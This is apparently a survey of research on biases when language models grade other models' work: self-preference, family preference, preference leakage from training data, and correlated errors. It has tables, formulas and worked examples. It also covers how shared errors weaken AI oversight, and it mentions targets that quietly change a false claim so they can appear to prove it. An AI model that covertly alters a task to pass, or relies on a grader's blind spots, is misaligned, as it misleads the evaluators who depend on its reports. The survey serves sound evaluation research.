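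Gemini and Claude overrated their own proofs by 23.2 points in total and each other's by 25.1. A grader's general leniency adds equally to both totals, and so does any feature of a model's proofs that raises every grader's marks. On balance, then, the two models did not favour themselves. GPT-5.4 can't be included in this comparison because its proofs were so close to full marks that there was hardly any room to overrate them.

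The models may have influenced the human grades, because the reviewers read the models' explanations and started from an automated grade that was usually the lowest of the three. This could have pulled the human grades towards those of GPT-5.4, the strictest grader. Any such influence doesn't affect the comparison of totals, because the human grades cancel out. A more serious limitation is that the competition has only six problems. The procedure may also have removed some bias, since Gemini rewrote every proof in a standard format before grading and the graders used detailed marking schemes.

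### Holding the answer fixed

Where no human grades exist, other models' grades can serve as the comparison. Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, had eight models answer 620 clinical questions that practising US physicians had submitted to OpenEvidence, a medical question-answering service. Each model then ranked all eight answers to every question without seeing who had written them. The main measure has the same form as the one in the translation experiment, but with the sign reversed, so a positive number means that a model favours itself:

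rank bias = average rank from the other seven models − rank from the answer's own model

Every grader ranks the same answers, so the quality of each answer cancels out. Leniency can't affect the result either, because each grader must use every rank from first to eighth exactly once.

The table also includes the difference in scores, which range from 0 to 5. A positive difference means a model scored its own answers higher than the others did. The two columns of average ranks are calculated from the published results.

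| Model | Rank from the others | Rank from itself | Rank bias | Score difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 4.7 | 1.7 | +2.94 | +0.32 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 3.6 | 1.4 | +2.22 | −0.75 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 4.1 | 2.8 | +1.24 | +0.67 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0 | 1.0 | +0.97 | +0.02 |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | 6.6 | 5.9 | +0.73 | +0.64 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.7 | 4.0 | +0.68 | +0.55 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 4.5 | 3.8 | +0.65 | −0.09 |
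| Qwen 3.8 27B | 7.0 | 6.7 | +0.32 | 0.00 |

All eight models favoured their own answers, by 1.22 places on average. Simpler measures would have missed some of this. Qwen 3.8 27B ranked its own answer above a competitor's only 19% of the time, so if we only counted wins, it would seem to underrate its own answers. Terra scored its own answers three-quarters of a point lower than the other models did but ranked them more than two places higher, so it must give low scores in general.

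However, a model can't rank itself higher than first, which limits its rank bias. The other models placed Opus 5 second on average, so its bias could hardly have exceeded one place, and it was 0.97. The order of the models in the table therefore doesn't reliably show which of them is most inclined to favour itself.

Some of the models could be right about their own answers and wrong about the others', but not all of them can be. The ranks they gave themselves average about 3.4, whereas the true ranks of eight answers must average 4.5. So the models placed themselves about 1.07 places too high on average, whatever the correct order is. The published figure of 1.22 is slightly higher because a grader that moves its own answer up also pushes the other seven down. Ansari and colleagues have not finished their physician review of the answers, so it is still unclear which models overrate themselves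 most.

The bias hardly changed when the graders received no list of criteria, and it didn't clearly depend on the medical specialty. It was about half as large, between 0.53 and 0.62 places, when the models ranked 200 consultations in which each had played the doctor to a simulated patient. Longer answers got better ranks from all the graders, but length doesn't explain the self-preference, which was weaker for a model's longer-than-usual answers in the single questions and stronger in the consultations.

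### Less uniform results

In *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested whether models favor their own answers over others of equal quality. They had 20 models answer 100 general questions, and two other models, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored the answers from 0 to 10. The researchers treated two answers as equal if their average scores were within 0.25 of each other. Each of the 20 models then chose between its own answer and an equal one twice, with the order swapped the second time, and the researchers counted how often it picked its own both times. From this they subtracted a baseline, how often the same model picked a given answer both times when neither was its own.

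LongCat-Flash-Chat, a model from the Chinese company Meituan, picked its own answer both times in 74% of pairs. Its baseline was 43%, so its bias was +31 points. Claude Sonnet 4.5 picked its own in 19% of pairs, compared with a baseline of 42%. Of the 20 models, eight favoured their own answers, nine favoured other models' answers and three showed no clear bias. Seven were poor graders, choosing the better answer less than 80% of the time even when the scores were at least 2.5 points apart. Among the other 13, six favoured themselves and five favoured others.

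The baseline adjusts for graders that change their choice when the order of the answers changes. It doesn't remove general preferences for length or style, although Yang and colleagues say it does. When neither answer is the grader's own, either one can count as the given answer, so the baseline is just half the share of pairs in which the grader made the same choice in both orders. A model that writes short answers but prefers long ones would therefore seem biased against itself, which is one possible explanation for Claude's result.

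Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, removed writing style from the experiment. Ten models each made 30 sets of story ingredients, choosing 20 sentences per set from a fixed list of 200 that described events, characters, settings and styles. All ten then scored every set from 1 to 7 for qualities such as originality and coherence. Seven gave their own sets higher average scores than the other models' sets. Kimi K2.6 had the largest gap, 1.09 points, but nearly all the other graders also rated its sets highly.

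Chae and colleagues therefore fitted a model that separates self-preference from the grader's strictness and the quality of the sets:

score = overall average + self-preference + effect of the grader + effect of the author + effect of the particular set + remaining variation

Estimated this way, self-preference averaged 0.18 points. It fell to 0.003 without two graders, Llama 4 Maverick and Mistral Large 3, that gave nearly everything the same score. Such a grader can appear to favour itself if its own work is poor, because it doesn't mark that work down as the other graders do. Biases in opposite directions can also average out to near zero, and the estimates did vary considerably between graders.

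*CAREBench* (Krishna-Kumar, Lau and colleagues, 2026), a test of how models respond to child-safety risks, also found a small effect. It used Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 both as graders and among the targets. Failure rates showed no strong pattern of self-preference. The researchers then analysed 7,489 individual verdicts, allowing for each grader's strictness and each target's overall quality. The odds of an "unacceptable" verdict were about 30% lower when the grader and the target came from the same developer. If a response would otherwise have a 30% chance of that verdict, its chance falls to about 23%.

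The number of verdicts is a few short of what 500 prompts, five targets and three graders would produce. If that was the design, each grader's only target from its own developer was itself, so the effect is self-preference rather than a preference for models from the same developer. The effect was much smaller than the differences between targets and did not substantially change how they compared. The results are probably less certain than reported, because the analysis treats three verdicts on the same response as independent.

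### Recognition, familiarity and shared errors

One proposed reason that models favour their own answers is that they recognise them. In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (2024), Panickssery, Bowman and Feng found that models could pick out text they had written, such as news summaries, and that the models better at this favoured their own text more.

Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, proposed instead that models favor their own answers because the text is familiar. They measured *perplexity*, which is low when a text is easy for a model to predict, and found that graders scored low-perplexity texts more generously than people did. A model's own text tends to have low perplexity for that model, so it could get a high score even if the grader didn't recognize who wrote it.

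Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, tested both explanations with graders that worked through lists of specific criteria. They measured bias with a ratio that is above 1 when graders favour their own outputs. If familiarity were the whole cause, the ratio should fall to 1 when the outputs being compared have similar perplexity. Among the outputs with the lowest perplexity, it was 1.03 for medical conversations and 1.48 for programming problems. Familiarity could account for most of the bias in medicine, but apparently not in programming. The test provides little evidence about less predictable texts, because few of the graders' own outputs were in that range.

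Self-preference was stronger when the grader correctly identified an output as its own, with a ratio of 1.88 on the programming problems. This fits the recognition hypothesis but doesn't prove it, because a model may be more likely to say it wrote a text if it judges the text to be good. The favourable judgement would then come before the recognition.

The story experiment is evidence against a broad version of the familiarity hypothesis. The models' choices were distinctive enough that a simple program could identify which of the ten had chosen a set of sentences about 51% of the time, compared with 10% by chance. Even so, the graders did not favour their own choices on average. Familiar wording may still matter, since no model in the experiment had written the sentences they chose from.

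A grader can also favour its own answer because it repeats an error when grading. If a model answers that an octahedron has eight vertices, an error from the follow-up questioning described earlier, it may then mark that answer correct. It would also mark a competitor's answer correct if it contained this error, but its own answers are the most likely to contain it. In the exams that models wrote for themselves, wrong answer keys produced self-bias in the same way. None of the experiments described here measures how much self-preference comes from such errors.

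Some mistaken votes for a model's own answer result from poor grading rather than self-preference. A model that can't solve a problem will also struggle to grade it. Suppose a grader wrongly prefers its own incorrect answer on 30% of hard problems, but would wrongly prefer another model's incorrect answer on 27% of them. Then only three of the 30 percentage points come from favouring itself. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, criticise earlier studies for failing to separate self-preference from answer quality. They attribute almost 90% of the measured effect to graders' difficulty in judging quality, according to Chae and colleagues.

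That estimate is hard to apply to the medical rankings. A grader's random mistakes would move its own answer down as often as up, unless the answer was already near the top or bottom of the list. They would not lift the five models that the others placed near the middle, let alone Opus 5 in second place. Errors that a model makes both when answering and when grading could lift them, as could applying the same idea of a good answer to both tasks. For example, a model that tends to include every possible diagnosis may also value thoroughness when it grades.

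### Hiding and showing the author

Hiding which model wrote each answer did not reduce the graders' bias towards their own answers. To test whether recognising a name caused the bias, Ansari and colleagues repeated the rankings for 200 questions with every answer labelled with its author. The average bias was 1.24 places with the names hidden and 1.15 with the names shown. The change was small for every model, and only Opus 5's remained statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

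Chae and colleagues got a different result in the second part of their story experiment. They paired sets that a grader had scored almost equally, one chosen by the grader and one by another model. The grader then scored each set again, sometimes with the label "your own selection" and sometimes with a label attributing it to another language model. Half the labels were false. A set scored 0.43 points higher on the seven-point scale with the "own" label, regardless of which model had chosen it. All ten graders gave higher scores under that label. Six of them scored sets labelled as their own higher than they had without labels, and sets labelled as another model's lower.

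The effect also appeared, but more weakly, when the models graded research proposals that Claude Haiku 4.5 had rewritten in a uniform style. The "own" label raised the overall score by about 0.2 points out of 10 and the novelty and excitement scores by similar amounts, but it lowered the feasibility score by 0.12.

The wording of the labels may explain why the two studies disagree. Ansari and colleagues used model names, and a model may not connect a name such as "GPT-5.6 Sol" with itself. Names also carry reputations, and Chae and colleagues cite earlier work in which the label "Claude" raised scores from several graders and "Gemini" lowered them. If every grader ranks a well-known model higher because of its name, rank bias doesn't change, because it measures only the difference between how a model ranks its own answers and how the other models rank them. The medical graders also ranked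 eight answers against one another, whereas the story graders scored one set at a time, and scoring that way may give a label more influence.

Testers seem to gain little by hiding models' names, but asking a model to review "your previous answer" could raise the score through that phrase alone.

### When there is a correct answer to compare with

Self-preference should matter least when the grader only has to compare an answer with a known correct one. In MathArena's final-answer questions, a model decides whether the target's answer is equivalent to the reference answer. Dekoninck and colleagues found that this grader agreed with previously established verdicts on 99.65% of responses. Even if every error had gone in the same direction, the average score could have shifted by only about a third of a percentage point.

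A reference answer helps less when many answers would be acceptable. In *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias*, Koyama, Wada and colleagues (2026) had 12 models write captions for 4,500 photographs and score their own and one another's captions, once with human-written captions for comparison and once without. They adjusted the scores for each grader's leniency and compared the 12 graders' scores for each model's captions. All 12 models favoured their own captions, with and without the human ones. A human caption shows one good way to describe a photograph but doesn't settle whether another description is better.

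These results establish the direction of the bias better than its size. Koyama and colleagues express each score in standard deviations from the graders' average. InternVL2.5-8B had the largest self-preference, at 3.02, and the highest possible value with 12 graders is about 3.3. But a tiny difference in the original scores can produce a value that high if the other graders agree closely.

The size of the bias seems to depend on whether the grader is given the correct answer. It isn't always largest in open-ended tasks, since in the study by Pombal and colleagues, the ratio for outputs with similar perplexity was higher for programming, where a program either works or doesn't, than for medical conversations. The breakdown by type of task in the study by Yang and colleagues can't be used to settle the question because its figures are inconsistent. One Qwen model has a bias of at least 34 points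 in each of the three types that make up 86% of the questions, but only 12 points overall, which is arithmetically impossible.

A model that prefers its own answers to human ones may prefer machine-written text in general, so testing for self-preference requires comparisons with other models' output. Ansari and colleagues cite a study in which models favoured machine-written clinical answers over human ones, mainly because of their length and language. Long answers scored well even when the researchers paired them with unrelated questions.

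Changing the grading instructions can reduce the bias somewhat. Yang and colleagues had four strongly biased models compare two answers separately on relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity. The answer that won on most of these criteria won overall. This makes it harder for one appealing feature, such as a familiar layout, to decide the comparison. The bias fell by 31.5% on average, and the graders remained about as good at recognising clearly better answers. But LongCat's bias fell by 70%, so the other three averaged a reduction of less than 20%. Asking the graders to explain their reasoning before choosing sometimes slightly increased the bias.

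## When models grade each other

Using a different model as the grader avoids self-preference, because the grader wrote none of the answers. But it may still favour the target's answers if the two models are related, and it may accept a wrong answer because it would have made the same mistake.

### Family preference

*Family preference* is a grader's tendency to score outputs from its own developer's or lineage's models higher than their quality warrants. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) measured it across four families of open models from 2024. Each family supplied one answer to each of 194 prompts. A grader from each family then compared every pair of answers to each prompt in both orders, for a total of 9,312 judgements. No grader in this main experiment judged its own answers.

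A grader's preference for its own family's answers doesn't by itself show bias, because those answers may be better. Qwen's grader preferred Qwen's answers in 62% of their comparisons and the other families' answers in an average of 46%, but the other three graders also rated Qwen's answers highest. Yi's grader showed no such gap, but it could still be biased, because the other graders rated Yi's answers lowest. Awuni and colleagues therefore compared how different graders rated the same answers. The table shows how often each family's answers won.

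| Family of the answers | According to its own family's grader | According to the other three | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 | 54.3% | 45.9% | +8.4 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 62.0% | 54.4% | +7.6 |
| Yi 1.5 | 49.7% | 42.1% | +7.6 |
| Llama 3.1 | 54.2% | 50.9% | +3.4 |

The average difference is 6.7 points, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 8.4. Part of it arises because the other graders also favour their own families. When Yi's grader favours a Yi answer over a Qwen one, it lowers Qwen's score in the third column. If every grader gives its own family the same advantage and is otherwise neutral, that advantage is about five points.

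Differences in overall quality cancel out, as in the medical rankings in the previous section. As a further check, two people compared 400 pairs without knowing which models had written them. Adjusting for the verdicts they agreed on barely changed the estimated family preference. This check is fairly weak because they agreed on only two-thirds of the pairs.

The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. The graders changed their verdict in 55% of cases when the order of the answers was reversed, and Gemma's grader did so in 79%. A changed verdict counts as a tie, so it adds nothing to the measured preference. Among pairs with a stable verdict, the preference was 21 points, but many more of these pairs came from Qwen's grader than from Gemma's. Without Qwen's grader, the average over all pairs drops to 3.7 points. A repetition with smaller graders gave 6.6 points, almost the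 same as the main result, but it reused the same answers. If the larger models didn't write those answers, the smaller ones presumably did, and in that case the repetition measured self-preference.

Familiarity may explain much of the graders' preference for text by related models. The graders typically gave each word fragment a probability of about 50% when a related model had written the text and 25% when a model from another family had. Adjusting for this difference reduced the estimated preference by 61%. This doesn't prove that familiarity causes the preference, since something else about a text might make the grader find it both predictable and good.

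A grader can also rate its own model family lower than other graders do. In *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning*, Stahl, Ziegenbein and Wachsmuth (2026) had large Gemma, Llama and Qwen models compare feedback from smaller models in the same families. The Gemma grader gave its own family a win rate 3.8 points higher than the other two graders did, and the Llama grader gave its family a win rate 2.6 points higher. The Qwen grader gave its family a win rate 2.8 points lower.

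Awuni and colleagues had used the same three large models, so a change of model can't explain Qwen's change from +7.6 to −2.8. The difference in task may explain it. Stahl and colleagues had also trained some of the feedback writers to be specific and helpful, which could have made those writers' text less typical of their model family. They report no margins of error, and differences this small could be partly chance.

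The medical rankings suggest a larger effect in newer models. Ansari and colleagues found that graders from an answer's own family ranked it 1.27 places higher than graders from other families did. That average includes the model that wrote the answer, but we can estimate the effect for the other model in its family. Each family had two graders, and a model ranked its own answer 1.22 places higher than the other seven graders did. If the family average gives both graders equal weight, the model that wrote the answer ranked it about 1.4 places higher than graders from other families did, and the other model in its family ranked it about 1.2 places higher. Replacing a model with the other one from its family would then have removed little of the bias.

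### When the grader helped to train the target

A grader can also be related to a model from another developer. Developers often train models on text written by a stronger model, and the trained model may pick up habits that the stronger model rates highly. *Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) is named for the unearned advantage a model gains when its grader wrote its training data or is related to the model that did.

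They had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each write answers to the same 30,000 prompts. They then trained three copies of a smaller model, one on each set of answers, and had the teachers compare the students' work. For each pair of students, they calculated

excess = (win rate from its own teacher − average win rate from both teachers) ÷ average win rate from both teachers

and averaged the excess over the two students. Suppose that the students are equally good, but each teacher prefers its own student 60% of the time. Each student then has a win rate of 60% from its own teacher and 40% from the other, so the leakage score is (60 − 50) ÷ 50 = 20%.

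With Mistral-7B as the student, the score was 23.6% for the pair GPT-4o and Gemini, 16.4% for Llama and Gemini, and −0.1% for GPT-4o and Llama. The pattern was similar with Qwen students. The score depends on how differently two teachers treat the same students, so two teachers with the same preferences would score zero even if both were biased against other teachers' students. The near-zero score therefore doesn't show that GPT-4o and Llama grade fairly.

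Li and colleagues then varied the link between the grader and the model that wrote the training data, using the GPT-4o and Gemini pair.

| Writer of the training data | Leakage score |
|---|---|
| The grader itself | 23.6% |
| A student of the grader | 19.3% to 22.3% |
| A close relative of the grader | 8.9% |
| A more distant relative of the grader | 2.8% |

The second row is perhaps the most troubling, because the preference was almost as strong after passing through an intermediate model. The last row may understate the problem, because its graders, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Gemini 1.0 Pro, are weaker models, and a grader that often chose at random would also score near zero.

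The effect also depends on how the student learns. When the teachers only chose the better of two answers and the student learned from those choices, the score fell to 5.2%. The effect disappeared when the student only saw a few of the teacher's answers as examples in its prompt. In ordinary training, the score rose steadily as the teacher's share of the data increased, and no share was obviously safe.

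Recognition does not seem to explain why the graders favour their students. When asked to identify their students' answers, they did about as well as guessing, although a small program trained for the purpose could tell the three students apart 82% of the time. Style seems to be part of the cause. When another model rewrote the answers to remove their typical style while keeping the content, the score fell from 17.5% to 9.0% for the GPT and Gemini pair, but only from 18.8% to 14.6% for Llama and Gemini. The bias was also smallest on mathematical questions, which leave less room for taste.

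A tester can choose a grader from a different developer than the target's, but preference leakage is harder to avoid because few developers disclose what text they trained their models on.

### Mistakes that models share

A grader that favours no model can still make the same mistakes as the model it grades. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often two models picked the same wrong option when both answered a multiple-choice question wrongly.

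In a collection of 71 models from the HELM leaderboard, where questions have four options, two models that were both wrong on a question chose the same answer 60% of the time. Random choices among the three wrong options would match 33% of the time. In a collection of 349 models from the company Hugging Face, where most questions have ten options, the models' wrong answers matched 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random choices.

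Using models from different developers helps only a little. On HELM, sharing a developer raised the rate of agreement by 2.2 points, but the rate was 13.5 points higher when the two models were each one standard deviation more accurate than average. In the Hugging Face collection, sharing a developer raised the rate by 6.6 points, the same difference in accuracy raised it by 5.0, and sharing a basic design added another 7.6.

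Some of this agreement may have innocent causes. Some wrong options are more tempting than others, to people as well as models. The answer key can also be wrong, so that two good models are both marked wrong for giving the same correct answer. Questions with wrong keys would make up a larger share of the apparent mistakes of accurate models. But these explanations hardly fit the most extreme case, in which a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions both got wrong. Kim and colleagues know of no publicly stated connection between the two.

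The study also tested what happens when one model's answers serve as the key for grading the others. Suppose the grader gets 80 of 100 questions right and the target gets 60 right, with both right on 55 and both wrong on 15. If they give the same wrong answer to nine of those 15, the target's score is 55 + 9 = 64, four points too high. Now suppose a stronger target gets 90 right, including 75 of the grader's 80. It loses 15 points on questions that only it got right. Even if it gains three for shared mistakes, its score is only 78, which is 12 points too low. The graders in the study did tend to overrate weaker models and underrate stronger ones, and they often overrated weaker models from their own developer the most.

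Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, studied whether graders favour models that resemble them. Simply counting how often two models agree would not work, because accurate models agree often just by being right. They therefore use a measure that subtracts the agreement one would expect from independent models:

similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) ÷ (1 − expected agreement)

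The observed agreement is the chance that both models choose the same option, based on the probabilities they give to each. For questions with n options, and models that give the correct one average probabilities of a and b,

expected agreement = ab + (1 − a)(1 − b) ÷ (n − 1)

The first term is the chance that both are right, and the second is the chance that both pick the same wrong option. With a = b = 0.9 and four options, the expected agreement is 0.81 + 0.003, or about 0.813. If the models actually agree 90% of the time, their similarity is (0.900 − 0.813) ÷ (1 − 0.813), which is about 0.46. A similarity of 0 means they agree as often as independent models would.

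Nine graders then marked 39 models' written answers as right or wrong without an answer key. All nine gave higher scores to models more similar to themselves, even after adjusting for the models' real accuracy, with adjusted correlations from 0.35 to 0.65. For example, a large Qwen model marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a large Llama model's, although the small Qwen model had scored lower than the Llama model on the multiple-choice version of the test (41% against 51%).

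Goel and colleagues also found that more accurate models made more similar mistakes. They sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those in its group from other developers. The difficulty of the questions explained little of the trend. If the trend has continued, testers now have fewer truly independent graders to choose from, but the study covered only multiple-choice questions and open models available by early 2025.

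Graders from different developers may also share preferences. In An (2026), *Orchestrating LLM Agents for Scientific Research*, a GPT and a Gemini model each wrote about 1,000 mathematics questions in the style of the SAT, a US college entrance test. Both then graded all the questions, along with real ones from the test's publisher, on a five-point scale. Both gave the real questions the lowest average, but by no more than 0.09 points. The graders may prefer questions written by models, or some of the real questions may have been damaged when another model extracted them from PDF files, despite a filter for incomplete items.

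### How often both models fail

Shared mistakes matter because a second model is useful only if it is right when the first is wrong. Suppose that the target gets a share p of the items wrong and the grader gives the wrong verdict on the same share, though not necessarily on the same items. The chance that both fail on an item is

P(both fail) = p² + ρp(1 − p)

The first term, p², is the chance that both fail if their errors are independent. The second term, ρp(1 − p), is the amount that correlation adds. Here ρ is the correlation between their errors, which is 0 if they are independent and 1 if the two always fail together. Correlation can add at most p(1 − p), because that brings the total to p, and the two can't both fail more often than either one does.

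If a model and its grader each err on 10% of items and their errors are independent, both err on 0.10² = 1% of items. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, both err on 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.10 × 0.90 = 0.055, or 5.5%. Out of 100 answers, the model gets ten wrong. An independent grader catches nine of these on average, but the correlated one catches only 4.5, even though both graders are right 90% of the time.

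The target's overall score would not reveal the problem. The correlated grader accepts 5.5 wrong answers and rejects 4.5 correct ones, so it reports an accuracy of 91%, close to the true 90%. The independent grader accepts one wrong answer and rejects nine correct ones, so it reports 82%. The independent grader's estimate is less accurate, but it finds twice as many of the target's mistakes.

Gorbett and colleagues measured correlations of 0.36 for models from the same developer and 0.26 for mixed pairs. If each model had a 10% error rate, both would fail on 4.2% of items in a same-developer pair and 3.3% in a mixed pair. Using a grader from another developer therefore helps, but 3.3% is still far above the 1% that independent errors would give.

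Correlation between models' errors becomes relatively more important as models improve. If two models each err on 1% of items, independent errors coincide on 0.01% of items, while a correlation of 0.5 raises this to about 0.5%, roughly 50 times the independent rate. If each model errs on 10% of items, the same correlation raises the rate to 5.5 times the independent rate.

### Tasks where the choice of grader matters less

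On some tasks, different graders reach nearly the same verdicts. BrokenArXiv, one of MathArena's benchmarks, asks a model to try to prove a mathematical claim that is known to be false. In the current version, each claim is one that a recent paper has refuted, such as a conjecture to which the paper found a counterexample. The grader sorts the response into one of four categories:

| What the target does | Points |
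|---|---|
| Claims to have proved the false statement | 0 |
| Quietly changes the statement and proves the new version | 1 |
| Admits to changing the statement or to lacking a full proof | 2 |
| Points out that the statement is false | 3 |

Dekoninck and colleagues had Gemini 3.8 Flash grade the responses of 11 models. When they repeated the grading with three stronger models, GPT-6.1 Sol matched the original verdict on 96.9% of responses, Gemini 4 Argon on 97.7% and Opus 5.5 on 98.3%.

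The task is easy to grade because any claimed proof must be wrong, so the grader doesn't have to find the error. It mostly has to read what the target says it has done, so a gap in mathematical knowledge that it shares with the target will seldom matter. The grader still has to do some mathematics, because a response can earn at most one point if the changed statement still contradicts the paper. By contrast, when models graded complete proofs for USA Mathematical Olympiad problems, their scores for Claude's proofs differed by as much as 19 points.

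High agreement could still hide mistakes that all the graders make, so a person also labelled 100 responses. The original grader matched 95 of these labels, and a review showed that the person was wrong in three of the five disagreements.

The four graders were also among the 11 targets, and their scores show no clear preference for themselves or related models. GPT-6.1 Sol scored its own responses slightly lower than the other three graders did. Gemini 4 Argon received its lowest score, 51.5%, from Gemini 3.8 Flash. It received its highest, 53.8%, from itself, but GPT-6.1 Sol's score for it was almost as high, at 53.5%.

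The graders disagreed substantially only about Muse Spark Open. Its score rose by 5.0 to 7.5 points with the three new graders, enough to move it above Grok 4.7 with each of them. Some of its answers were ambiguous or incomplete, which made them harder to sort. No other model's score moved by more than 2.3 points.

A grader can also do well without a known answer if it has the source material to check against. In *A Two-Stage LLM Framework for Accessible and Verified XAI Explanations*, Mermigkis, Metaxakis and colleagues (2026) had one model explain technical data, such as a list of the factors that most influenced a prediction, in ordinary language. A model from another family then compared the explanation with the data. People had marked which explanations were correct.

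About 78% of the explanations by gpt-oss-20b were correct, so a checker that accepted them all would be right about 78% of the time. Qwen3 30B was right 95% of the time. DeepSeek-R1 14B, although also from a different family, tended to accept wrong explanations. Qwen3 was the best checker but made the most mistakes as a writer, with errors in 41% of its explanations, so skill at writing was a poor guide to skill at checking. Mermigkis and colleagues did not have any model check its own work, so the experiment can't show how much of the benefit came from using a different model.

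## Combining models so that their biases cancel

The right grader can do well alone, like the checker at the end of the previous section, but testers seldom know in advance which model to choose. They can instead combine several models so that each one's biases count for less. This works better the more the models' biases differ.

### Pooling tests from several writers

Yuan and colleagues, who measured self-bias on model-written tests, also developed a method to reduce it, called Silencer. Several models write tests for the same task in four steps:

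1. Each writer lists topics and other attributes that a question could have. It then sees everyone's lists and merges the best entries, so its questions no longer come only from its own ideas.
2. A randomly chosen writer rewords each question.
3. All the writers answer every question. The original writer compares their answers and reasoning with its own key and corrects the key if it changes its mind.
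4. The method merges the tests into one, taking more questions from tests whose results agree with the combined results.

The first three steps address the three causes of self-bias described earlier, in the same order. The table shows the effect of each step when models wrote tests with BenchMaker, averaged over mathematics, language understanding and commonsense reasoning. The last column shows how closely models' scores on the test followed their scores on a human-made benchmark.

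| Version | Self-bias | Correlation with human-made benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Each writer's test on its own | 0.104 | 0.705 |
| Shared topics only | 0.100 | 0.712 |
| Rewording only | 0.098 | 0.710 |
| Corrected keys only | 0.090 | 0.731 |
| All three | 0.082 | 0.738 |
| All three, tests pooled equally | 0.016 | 0.833 |
| All three, tests pooled by weight | 0.007 | 0.863 |

With the simpler AttrPrompt procedure included, the average correlation rose from 0.655 to 0.833.

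Most of the improvement comes from pooling the tests, which dilutes each writer's advantage. Dilution alone would reduce a self-bias of 0.10 to about 0.033 with three writers and 0.014 with seven. The measured values were 0.031 and 0.008, perhaps because a model also loses points when another writer's answer key is wrong. A model that wrote none of the questions has no such advantage, so a pooled test may still slightly favor the writers over it.

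Correcting the keys helped more than the other two changes to the questions, but it left many errors. According to OpenAI's o3-mini, the share of correct keys rose only from 87.7% to 89.2%, and Gemini's fell slightly. A mistake that most of the writers share survives this step because their answers appear to confirm it. The whole method uses about 30% more tokens than ordinary test writing.

### Weighting each test by its agreement with the rest

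The fourth step has to estimate which tests are biased without a human-made benchmark, so Yuan and colleagues use the combined test as a substitute. The calculation starts with equal weights and repeats two steps until the weights stop changing:

model's combined score = sum of (weight of each test × model's relative score on it)

new weight of a test = correlation between its scores and the combined scores

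Negative correlations count as practically zero, and the weights are scaled to add up to 1.

Suppose models A, B and C each write a test. A's test is fair, B's overrates B by 0.1, and C's overrates C by 0.3. The table shows the relative scores, where 1 is the average.

| Model | A's test | B's test | C's test | Equal weights | Final weights | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.2 | 1.1 | 1.0 | 1.10 | 1.15 | 1.2 |
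| B | 1.0 | 1.1 | 0.9 | 1.00 | 1.05 | 1.0 |
| C | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1.1 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.8 |

With equal weights, the combined scores are 1.10, 1.00 and 0.90. A's test has a correlation of 1.00 with them, B's 0.87 and C's −0.50. C's test therefore gets a weight of 0, and the other two get 1.00 ÷ 1.87 = 0.54 and 0.87 ÷ 1.87 = 0.46. In the next round, the combined scores are about 1.15, 1.05 and 0.80, and the correlations are 0.98, 0.96 and −0.68. The weights of A's and B's tests soon settle at about one half each.

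The calculation removes the most biased test, but it hardly distinguishes A's fair test from B's mildly biased one. It also doesn't use the true values, so if C were really the best model, and A's and B's tests shared a mistake that hid this, the weights would be the same and the calculation would remove the only fair test.

Weighting also needs enough writers. With three, the weights had a correlation of only 0.45 with the writers' actual self-bias, and the combined test was hardly better than with equal weights. With seven, that correlation was 0.95, and the test's correlation with the human-made benchmark rose from 0.937 to 0.955.

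### Removing repetitive texts

Open-ended tasks have no answer key to correct. In their translation experiment, Xu and colleagues tried to reduce self-bias by selecting more varied texts. For each of a model's 200 texts, they measured the overlap with that model's five most similar texts. They kept the 50 with the least overlap and compared them with 50 random texts and the 50 with the most overlap. A negative number in the table means that a model favours itself.

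| Model's role | Texts | Gemini | GPT-4.1 | Claude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing only | Most repetitive | −0.240 | −0.296 | −0.205 |
| Writing only | Random | −0.207 | −0.240 | −0.053 |
| Writing only | Most varied | −0.170 | −0.195 | +0.045 |
| Writing and grading | Most repetitive | −0.400 | −0.280 | −0.685 |
| Writing and grading | Random | −0.342 | −0.256 | −0.616 |
| Writing and grading | Most varied | −0.250 | −0.265 | −0.600 |

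The earlier finding that variety reduces self-bias came from comparing the most varied texts with the most repetitive. When the models also graded, the difference in bias was significant only for Gemini and Claude. But a tester who doesn't filter for variety would get something like the random texts. Compared with those, filtering reduced the bias by just under a fifth for Gemini and GPT-4.1 when they only wrote the texts. When the models also graded, it reduced Gemini's bias by about a quarter, barely changed Claude's and slightly increased GPT-4.1's. This is to be expected if much of the bias comes from grading, which filtering the texts doesn't correct.

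The method requires four times as many texts as the final test uses. Having another model paraphrase the texts might remove more of the writer's style, but Xu and colleagues warn that it could introduce the paraphraser's biases instead.

Leaving the test writer out of the comparison is often simpler. When Gemini, GPT-4.1 and Claude each wrote and graded a Bemba test for three weaker open models, all three test writers ranked Gemma 3 first, Mistral Large second and Qwen3 last. Such agreement is more likely when the models being compared differ widely in quality.

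### Qualifying exams and juries

A tester can also combine graders, and can first check whether each one is competent. Chu, Ai and colleagues (2024), in *PRE*, gave 11 models a qualifying exam in which they judged texts that people had already judged. A model became a grader only if it agreed with the people more than 60% of the time. The graders then voted, with weights that depended on their exam results:

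weight = log(p ÷ (1 − p))

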